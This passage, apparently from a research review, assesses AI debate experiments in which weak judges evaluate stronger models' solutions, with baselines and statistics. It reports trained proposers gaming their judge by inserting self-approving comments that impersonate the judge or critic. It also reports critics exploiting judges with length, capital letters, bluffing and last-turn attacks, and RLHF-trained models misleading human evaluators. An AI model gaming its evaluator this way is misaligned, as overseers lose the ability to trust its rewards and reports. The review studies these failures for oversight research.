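Elasky and colleagues let the critic choose whether to agree with the proposed solution. The critic and the proposer (the model that wrote the solution) then argued for two rounds before the judge gave a verdict. The May 2026 experiments used 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The judge evaluated the same solutions in every format, so only the text around them differed.

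In the paper's main comparison, debate raised macro-F1 compared with open consultancy by 14.0 points for one pair of models on programming, and by 14.0 and 15.7 points for two pairs on the puzzles. For the other two programming pairs, the differences were 1.4 and −0.2 points, neither significant.

The comparison with the answer-only judge is closer to the question of whether the judge needed a debate at all. An update from June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added competition mathematics and listed the macro-F1 of every format:

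| Task, debater and judge | Answer-only | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate | Full debate minus answer-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 | +18.7 points |
| Puzzles: Claude Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 | +15.2 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 | +17.2 |
| Code: gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 | +0.2 |
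| Code: Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 | +1.0 |
| Mathematics: Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 | +4.9 |
| Mathematics: gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 | −0.4 |
| Mathematics: Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 | −5.0 |

On code and puzzles, the same three pairs gain by similar amounts against either baseline. The results on mathematics are quite different, for reasons given below.

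In the three successful pairs, the critic's opening corrected whichever bias the judge had when working alone. The Qwen judge accepted wrong programs 35.0 points less often, and Gemini 3 Flash accepted wrong grids 20.5 points less often. The critic gave both judges something specific to check, such as an input on which the program fails or an example grid that doesn't fit the proposed rule. Claude Opus 4.5, which had been too strict, accepted correct grids 33.3 points more often and wrong ones 8.5 points more often.

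These changes raised Youden's J by about 0.37 for Qwen, 0.33 for Gemini and 0.25 for Opus, compared with changes of −0.04 and 0.04 for the two pairs that didn't benefit. If the critic had only made the judges more suspicious or more trusting, their verdicts on right and wrong solutions would have shifted in the same direction.

In these three pairs, judges gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals on 94 to 99 percent of the solutions. The help came from one independent opinion by a stronger model, which hardly counts as a debate.

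### When the judge checks the critic

According to Elasky and colleagues, some pairs gained and others did not because a gain requires both a critic more accurate than the answer-only judge and a judge that checks the critic's claims.

A debater can be the stronger model without meeting the first condition. gpt-oss-120B solves 67.7 percent of the programming problems alone and its judge, gpt-oss-20B, solves 59.0 percent, but the larger model was slightly worse as a critic than the smaller one was as an answer-only judge. The smaller Qwen pair has a wider gap in solving, 65.2 to 52.0 percent, but its critic's advantage was only 0.7 points.

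For the second condition, the researchers reviewed samples of verdicts and counted how often the judge had worked through the solution for itself. The table gives the share among verdicts that turned out to be correct:

| Debater and judge | Answer-only | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, 35B (code) | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash (puzzles) | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
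| Claude Opus 4.6, 4.5 (puzzles) | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, 20B (code) | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The two weakest judges largely stopped checking once they had a critic to read, and summarized its opinion instead.

This account is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish it. Both conditions hold in the three pairs that gained and both fail in the other two, so these results can't show which one matters. The rates also cover only correct verdicts, so they leave out cases where a judge erred by following a critic.

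In the June update, Elasky and colleagues report that the judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some drop is expected, because critics make their mistakes on harder questions. Still, the researchers conclude that the judge was probably rubber-stamping the critic much of the time. That is hard to reconcile with the judge checking 98 percent of its correct verdicts. Perhaps it does check, but only superficially, and then finds what the critic told it to find.

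In the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 was also within 3 points of the critic's, so the judge added little to the critic's assessment.

### A stronger judge and a second consultant

The gain for the larger Qwen pair depends heavily on how good the judge is alone. The earlier comparison of judge prompts showed part of this. Elasky and colleagues also replaced the 35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had written the solutions and the critiques, and had it judge the same transcripts:

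| Judge and prompt | Answer-only | Full debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original prompt | 0.661 | 0.833 | 17.2 points |
| 35B, simpler prompt | 0.746 | 0.847 | 10.1 |
| 122B, original prompt | 0.801 | 0.837 | 3.6 |
| 122B, simpler prompt | 0.788 | 0.839 | 5.1 |

The debate scores hardly change, and nearly all of the difference is in the baseline. This would be expected if the debate judge mostly adopts the critic's assessment, since the critic stayed the same throughout.

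Even in the bottom two rows, the critic's opening alone added 4.6 and 5.7 points for the 122B judge, and both gains are significant. But the same model wrote, criticized and judged the solution in these rows, so the gains came from having it look at its own work again. A majority vote of answer-only verdicts would also have given the model more than one look, so it is the obvious control here.

The simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's score in all four formats, by 2 to 7 points, partly because the judge's replies more often came in a form the scoring program couldn't read. Since the simpler prompt doesn't help every judge, an experimenter would have to tune the baseline prompt separately for each one.

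The paper's control for computation adds a second consultant, which defends its own solution to each programming problem. Macro-F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.717 for the larger Qwen pair, which could be chance (p = 0.24), and fell from 0.694 to 0.638 for the smaller one (p = 0.003). So more text from another advocate does not replace a critic. The control doesn't show how well the judge could have done with more computation of its own, because the judge got no extra votes and no extra time on any single solution.

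### Mathematics and faulty answer keys

The May paper deliberately excluded mathematics because its pilot debates had shown that a critic can approve a final number without testing the reasoning behind it. In a problem about handing out candy to 25 students, the proposer misread the question and answered 300, and the critic declared the derivation sound. In another problem, the final answer was right, but the critic had accepted the crucial step without checking it. Grading only the final answer would count the second critic as a success.

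The June update used final answers anyway, on three sets of competition problems, after the researchers corrected many of the labels in one set. Elasky and colleagues count mathematics as a success for debate in two of three pairs, because debate beat consultancy by 15.5 and 6.4 points of macro-F1.

Against the answer-only judge, the first of those gains falls to 4.9 points and the second vanishes. Consultancy was a poor baseline here because hearing the proposer defend its answer made the judge worse. The score of the larger Qwen pair's judge fell from 0.641 to 0.535, and the researchers found in the transcripts that these defences led judges to agree with wrong answers. Most of debate's 15.5-point lead over consultancy therefore reflects the harm consultancy did, rather than an improvement over a judge who sees only the solution. The choice of measure also enlarges the lead, which is 2.5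 points for this pair in plain accuracy.

For the weakest pair, the judge scored 5 points lower after a full debate than when it saw only the solution. Adding just the critic's opening left the score unchanged, so the drop came when the rebuttals were added. Against the answer-only baseline, debate helped in at most four of the eight rows, fewer than the five claimed in the update.

Faulty answer keys can distort the comparison in the other direction. In an earlier experiment by the same team on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, judges accepted wrong programs 90 percent of the time with a debate and 30 percent of the time without one. The team traced this to faulty tests. One task asked for a range of dates, including both ends, which gives ten dates for 1 to 10 January, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters returned ten, the judge agreed with them, and the scoring program marked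 the judge wrong. Elasky and colleagues found at least one flaw in 646 of the 1,140 tasks and left the set out of their main results.

That was reasonable, but researchers who look for faulty labels after a bad result should look just as hard after a good one. Otherwise the remaining datasets will tend to be those where debate did well.

### People and models with prior beliefs

Carro and colleagues used the older format, in which two debaters defend assigned statements, and tested people as well as models. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten little-known scientific and technological subjects. One pair is about whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only funded exploratory research. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each of which had three turns of at most 100 words. People made 507 judgements across five experiments.

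People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028). In consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

The debate percentages match 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after, with one answer per person. If that is the sample, the improvement is probably real, but accuracy after the debate isn't significantly better than guessing (p is between 0.1 and 0.2). More than half of the 16-point gain only brought accuracy up to 50 percent. The debate and consultancy groups ended about 9 points apart, a difference that chance could produce with so few people.

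The baseline also differs from an ordinary blind baseline, which estimates how often the intended judges are right without help. Here, about half of the judges held a false general belief by design. This makes corrections and losses equally easy to see, but the overall gain depends on the mix of judges the researchers chose.

GPT-5.2's accuracy, for example, rose from about 86 to 99 percent after the debate when its instructions contained a true belief (worked out from the reported averages). With a false belief, it fell from 16.7 to 5.6 percent. In the balanced design these changes nearly cancel, leaving a gain of 1 point. The same debates would raise accuracy by almost 11 points if nine judges in ten held the true belief, and lower it by almost 9 if nine in ten held the false one.

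Carro and colleagues also ran the models with no added beliefs, which is much closer to an ordinary blind baseline:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% |
| Average | 88.2% | 88.3% |

Only GPT-5.2's change is significant, and on average the debates had no effect. The three small open models all got worse. The most likely explanation for the larger models' results is that they already knew most of the facts from training, so the debaters had little to tell them. The human judges' situation was more like the story experiments than it first appears, because the debaters knew facts that the judges didn't, even though nobody hid a text from them.

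### Juries

The same study is unusual in letting the blind judges vote. When Carro and colleagues pooled people's answers in small groups, the majority was right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Weighting each vote by stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent. Both gains from debate are significant and slightly larger than the gain for single judges. Voting did little for the blind groups, as expected when the typical person is more likely to be wrong than right.

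In a separate condition, people went from 52.0 to 63.0 percent after reading a debate. Discussing it with each other did not raise that figure, which was 62.2 percent afterward.

Juries mostly didn't help model judges. The panels had three or seven members, and the researchers gave a bare majority of them either the true belief or the false one, so a majority vote starts near 50 percent almost by construction. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 50.5 to 53.8 percent after the debate, which isn't significant, and seven did no better. Forcing the three to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Panels that started with a majority holding the true belief were talked out of the right answer surprisingly often, and their accuracy fell from 92.6 to 81.9 percent.

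Panels of different models did better. When seven judges drew on five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent (p = 0.006). A judge who disagreed with all the others was more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one, while the opposite was true among copies of a single model. The mixed judges also had different invented personalities, so the improvement may not come from the mix of models.

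### Resolving the disagreement first

Jiang and colleagues compared debate with their method for resolving disagreements on 620 expert-level questions from three benchmarks. They kept only questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In their debates each model had to stick to its answer for five turns. In the alternative, each could adopt the other's answer at any point. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, and Jiang and colleagues report these average accuracies:

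| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Blind judge | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The better of the two experts, alone | 64.6% |

The debate judge's accuracy was almost 30 points higher than the blind judge's, but the two probably faced different tasks. The blind judge scored between 11 and 26 percent on individual benchmarks, which is far too low for a choice between two answers, so it presumably had to choose among all the options. The debate judge knew which two answers were in dispute, and guessing between them without reading the debate would score 50 percent. The blind judge's prompt also required a direct, concise answer, while the debate judge's prompt required it to assess the logic and evidence first.

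This study includes a blind baseline, but it can't show that debate helped. Two consultants who never replied to each other did better than debaters, which suggests that the exchange hurt these weak judges.

The 62.1 percent for disagreement resolution is hard to credit to the judge either. The experts reached agreement on at least 96 percent of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. The figure mostly measures how often two honest experts agree on the correct answer. An overseer who knew which expert was better would have been slightly more accurate by always trusting that expert.

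The collaborative exchange does carry information, though. Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a subset in which each expert was right about half the time, so that always trusting the same one would score 50 percent. Averaged over the twelve combinations of experts, judge and benchmark, disagreement resolution scored 58.8 percent and debate scored 42.4 percent. The researchers assume the experts are honest, and say both methods are vulnerable to dishonest ones.

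### Which gains would survive a stronger baseline

The strongest blind baseline would be the same judge with a prompt tuned for working alone, room to reason, and as many votes as the debate's cost allows. None of these experiments includes it:

| Experiment | Judge without a debate | How it answered | Votes | Debate's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, same material | Blind | Immediately | 1 | One small gain, one unclear result, two losses |
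| Elasky and colleagues, code and puzzles | Answer-only | Usually after working through the solution | 1 | 15 to 19 points of macro-F1 for three pairs, at most 1 for two |
| Elasky and colleagues, mathematics | Answer-only | As a verdict on the solution | 1 | 5, 0 and −5 points of macro-F1 |
| Carro and colleagues, people | The same person before the debate | With a confidence rating | 1, or a small group | 16 points, or 19 with voting |
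| Carro and colleagues, larger models | The same model before the debate | With a confidence rating | 1 | 0 on average |
| Jiang and colleagues | Blind, apparently with all the options | Directly | 1 | 30 points, but not a like-for-like comparison |

The puzzle results are the most likely to hold up, because the gains are large and neither judge could solve many of the puzzles alone. But there are only 120 puzzles, and nobody tried a second judge prompt on them. Claude Opus 4.5's main mistake was doubting correct grids, and an instruction saying that most solutions are correct might have partly fixed this without a critic.

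A better prompt has already cut the larger Qwen pair's gain on programming. Whether voting would cut it further depends on how often the judge repeats the same mistakes.

The 5 points on mathematics could easily go. GPT-3.5's gain in the 2024 experiment doesn't even survive a correction for testing four judges.

The experiments with people lack a control in which they read a short neutral article on the same subject, about as long as the debate. If people learned as much from the article, the arguing would have contributed nothing. Voting is not a worrying baseline for people, because the blind groups did vote and remained below 50 percent. A person who lacks a fact can't work it out by reasoning.

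The programming experiment would take the least work to complete, because Elasky and colleagues have published their prompts and the saved output of every round. Another team could collect five answer-only verdicts on each solution and five verdicts on each existing transcript without generating new debates.

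## Results when the debaters are trained to win

Most of the debaters described so far were not trained to persuade their judge. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, and training changes the arguments the judge reads. A debater rewarded for winning learns to use whatever persuades that particular judge, which may be better evidence or a better trick. A blind judge never reads the debaters' text, so training them doesn't change its accuracy on a fixed set of questions. If it scores 60 percent before training, it will still score 60 percent afterwards, while the debate judge's accuracy may go from 70 percent to 80, or to 50. Arnesen and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as their debaters trained, but that improvement isn't guaranteed.

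During training, the judge's verdict is the model's reward, so the main result is what the model has learned by the end. A developer who didn't use debate would still need a reward and would probably have the judge assess the model's solutions directly, so the matching baseline is a second model trained against this answer-only judge. Unlike a blind judge choosing between fixed options, an answer-only judge can become less accurate during training, because the model is rewarded for producing solutions the judge approves.

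### Training without a critic

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model trained with Qwen3-4B as its judge quickly earned higher scores from that judge, but showed only limited improvement when scored by gpt-oss-120b, a much stronger judge. In another run, the judge compared pairs of answers, and the model learned to restate the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met and the rival answer might not.

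*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that human evaluators, too, found a model's wrong answers more convincing after it was trained with human feedback, on both story questions and programming. The researchers counted how often people approved wrong answers, using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise, the trained model's remaining mistakes might have been harder to spot simply because they were on harder questions.

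### Measuring whether the judge still tracks the truth

A rising reward can mean that the solutions are getting better or that they are getting more persuasive. This invented example shows 100 solutions before and after a model learns to fool its judge:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions: accepted, rejected | 63, 7 | 62, 3 |
| Wrong solutions: accepted, rejected | 9, 21 | 28, 7 |
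| Reward (share accepted) | 72% | 90% |
| Model's accuracy | 70% | 65% |
| Judge's correlation with the truth | 0.61 | 0.24 |

The last row is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If TP and FN are the correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects, then

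MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

In the first column this is (63 × 21 − 9 × 7) / √(72 × 70 × 30 × 28), or 0.61.

The coefficient also depends on the share of solutions that are correct, so it can change even if the judge doesn't. A judge that always accepts 90 percent of correct solutions and 30 percent of wrong ones has an MCC of 0.62 when 66 percent of solutions are correct, 0.60 when 75 percent are, and 0.39 when 95 percent are. The effect is negligible between 66 and 75 percent, which is roughly the range of the main experiment on this question.

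### Training with a critic

Kenton and colleagues ran that experiment in 2026. They trained one model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, to play both the proposer and the critic, and it reasoned privately in each role before writing. They kept the judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, frozen. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for secondary-school students. The researchers used half of the problems for training and the other half to measure the results.

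The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution. If six accepted it, the proposer's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The baseline had no critic, and the proposer trained on eight verdicts from the same judge. The two judge prompts match closely, and the baseline prompt still describes a debate, with an absent critic who wins if the answer is wrong. Another run replaced the judge with the answer key, as an upper reference point.

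| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only judge | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge who also reads a critic | 74.7% | 4 |
| True labels | 77.3% | 1 |

The critic raised peak accuracy by 2.1 points, 45 percent of the gap between the baseline and the upper reference. It made a larger difference after the peak. In the baseline, reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge's correlation with the truth declined steadily. With a critic, the correlation persisted for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more useful than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

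The baseline proposer learned to write comments into its solutions as if it were the judge or the critic, approving its own work. About 90 percent of solutions contained such comments by 30 percent of the way through training, and almost all did by 60 percent. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss adds nine letters to a pile in order during the day, and a secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch and answered 128. The right answer is 704, because letter 9 may already have been typed or may arrive at any point in the afternoon. The proposer's solution also claimed that "Bob can't find flaws", referring to the absent critic, and the judge accepted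 the solution. This trick may have come from the proposer's prompt, which mentions both Bob and a judge who has to be convinced.

### How much of the gain to credit to the critic

The judge model solves 66.7 percent of the held-out problems when it tries each one once. Even training with the answer-only judge produced a model that scored 5.9 points higher than this. Comparing debate training only with the judge's own accuracy would show a gain of 8 points, but the critic accounts for only about a quarter of it. The single-attempt score is also a weak baseline. A majority vote over eight attempts would match the eight verdicts used in training and would probably score higher, but the paper doesn't report one.

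Kenton and colleagues put the probability that the critic raised peak accuracy at 99.87 percent. They acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Comparing runs at their peaks may also slightly favour debate, since a run that stays near its peak for longer has more chances to get a high score by chance. However, the four debate runs reached similar peaks despite using three different word limits and an alternative critic prompt.

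Training speed is a bigger concern. To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer to write solutions. The debate proposer had therefore changed less after the same number of steps, and may have had less chance to discover tricks.

There is some evidence against this explanation. When the researchers paired proposers and critics from different stages of training, neither role improved consistently after about 40 percent of the steps, so the debate runs seem to have levelled off rather than lagged behind. A baseline trained at the slower rate would test this more directly, but the paper doesn't include one. The result is good evidence that the full training setup avoids the baseline's collapse, but weaker evidence that the critic's arguments are the reason.

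### When the critic exploits the judge

A critic can also fool the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Accuracy then collapsed, according to a blog post by Kenton and colleagues. They limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, and now think that a trained critic will exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

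Even the short critiques relied on bold type, capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws. When one version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, it often did so early in training but rarely later, because the reward outweighed the instruction. The reward also outweighed a prompt that told the proposer to give wrong answers. Training brought the proposer's accuracy back to about the usual peak, with or without a critic.

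Kenton and colleagues can tolerate a dishonest critic because they keep only the proposer's first solution after training. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues one side regardless of the truth. However, the 100-word limit may be too short to explain a subtle error.

It may also make the comparison unfair, because the baseline had no equivalent rule against impersonating the judge. The researchers did try two other changes to training without a critic. One split solutions into short numbered steps, and the other had the judge choose between two solutions. Both did worse than the plain baseline.

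The judge may be limiting the critic. In a separate test with the answer key, the critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict.

In a concurrent experiment by another team, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, the critic exploited the judge while the proposer still improved. Both debaters were Qwen3-30B-A3B, the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and the questions were competition mathematics. Training with a critic made the proposer more accurate than answer-only training did, though less accurate than training on true labels did. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn everything in strong language. In the four-turn version, the critic first called the solution correct and then attacked it in the final turn, when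 the proposer could no longer reply.

Accuracy can rise under such a poor judge because the training compares several attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts 10 percent of correct solutions and 5 percent of wrong ones, its verdicts are nearly worthless, but correct solutions receive twice as much reward on average, so the proposer still learns to produce them. A falling correlation is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the model has stopped improving.

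The evidence for this result is thin. The team ran each condition once and put more work into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts. The methods performed about equally well with a second judge that was as strong as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues add that the debaters could already solve most of the problems, and that the team had capped the debaters' reasoning at 768 tokens. Some of the rise may come from learning to work within that cap.

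Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models on the prover-estimator protocol. The prover hardly changed, and they report no accuracy on new questions, so the study provides little evidence about judges.

### A judge without reasoning

Kenton and colleagues also repeated their experiment with a weakened judge, which couldn't reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than fifty words. Answer-only training went wrong much sooner with this judge. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer rebut the critique helped further, although rebuttals hadn't helped with the normal judge. With the rebuttal, the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a critic.

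This is the best evidence so far that a second exchange can matter, after Elasky and colleagues found no measurable benefit without training. The content of the exchanges was less encouraging, since the critic mostly bluffed and the proposer answered with accusations and text in capital letters. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it did without the rebuttal. A smaller model that does reason might respond differently from a judge weakened by preventing it from reasoning.

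### Picking the best of many samples

Training runs are expensive and hard to repeat, so in 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group, replaced training with selection. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, at a cost of about $500. The weaker model Qwen3.6-35B judged each exchange with a single "yes" or "no", and its probability of "yes" was the solution's score.

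Choosing the highest-scoring of *n* solutions imitates a proposer that has learned to please the judge. If the researchers rank N solutions from the lowest score to the highest and draw *n* at random, allowing repeats, the solution with rank *r* wins with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2 percent chance when n is 1, 18 percent when n is 10 and 33 percent when n is 20.

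On ten programming questions, out of 28 questions in the full study, selecting from up to 20 solutions without a critic raised the judge's scores but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the loss, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On grid puzzles, selection improved accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. On formal proofs, the critic helped but the rebuttal did harm. The researchers had chosen questions that Sonnet usually failed, but 30 questions picked more randomly showed similar trends.

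Two of their controls bear on the baseline. The first gave the proposer as many extra thinking tokens as the longest debate used, which did worse than debate on programs and puzzles but better on proofs. The second, on the programming questions, let the judge reason before answering and sampled it eight times. This changed accuracy considerably only when there was no critic, where it rose, so part of debate's advantage had come from not letting the judge reason.

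Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a random one barely changed accuracy, although the uncertainty is too large to rule out a small benefit. A follow-up comment on the study suggests that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped much more. Averaging resembles a vote, so a fair baseline would give the answer-only judge the same number of reasoned verdicts.

A critique that the researchers present as a success shows how little the judge may check. The program was supposed to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a branching network. The critic's counterexample was a centre with two neighbours, for which the program gave 6 and the critic gave 4 as the correct answer. The judge's confidence in the program fell to zero, compared with 59 percent after a weaker critique. The program and the critic were both wrong, because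 the correct answer is 5. It takes one move to reach the first neighbour, then four on average to reach the other.

Selection can only choose among solutions the model already writes, so it could hardly have produced the fake approvals that spread through the baseline in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. It also can't show a trick spreading from one question to another. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their problems, skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did.

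These limits matter most when deciding whether the critic needs training. The selection experiment suggests that a fixed critic is enough, but in preliminary training runs by Kenton and colleagues, using a fixed critic worked no better than using none. During long training, a proposer may learn to beat a critic that never changes, and choosing among 20 samples would not reveal this.
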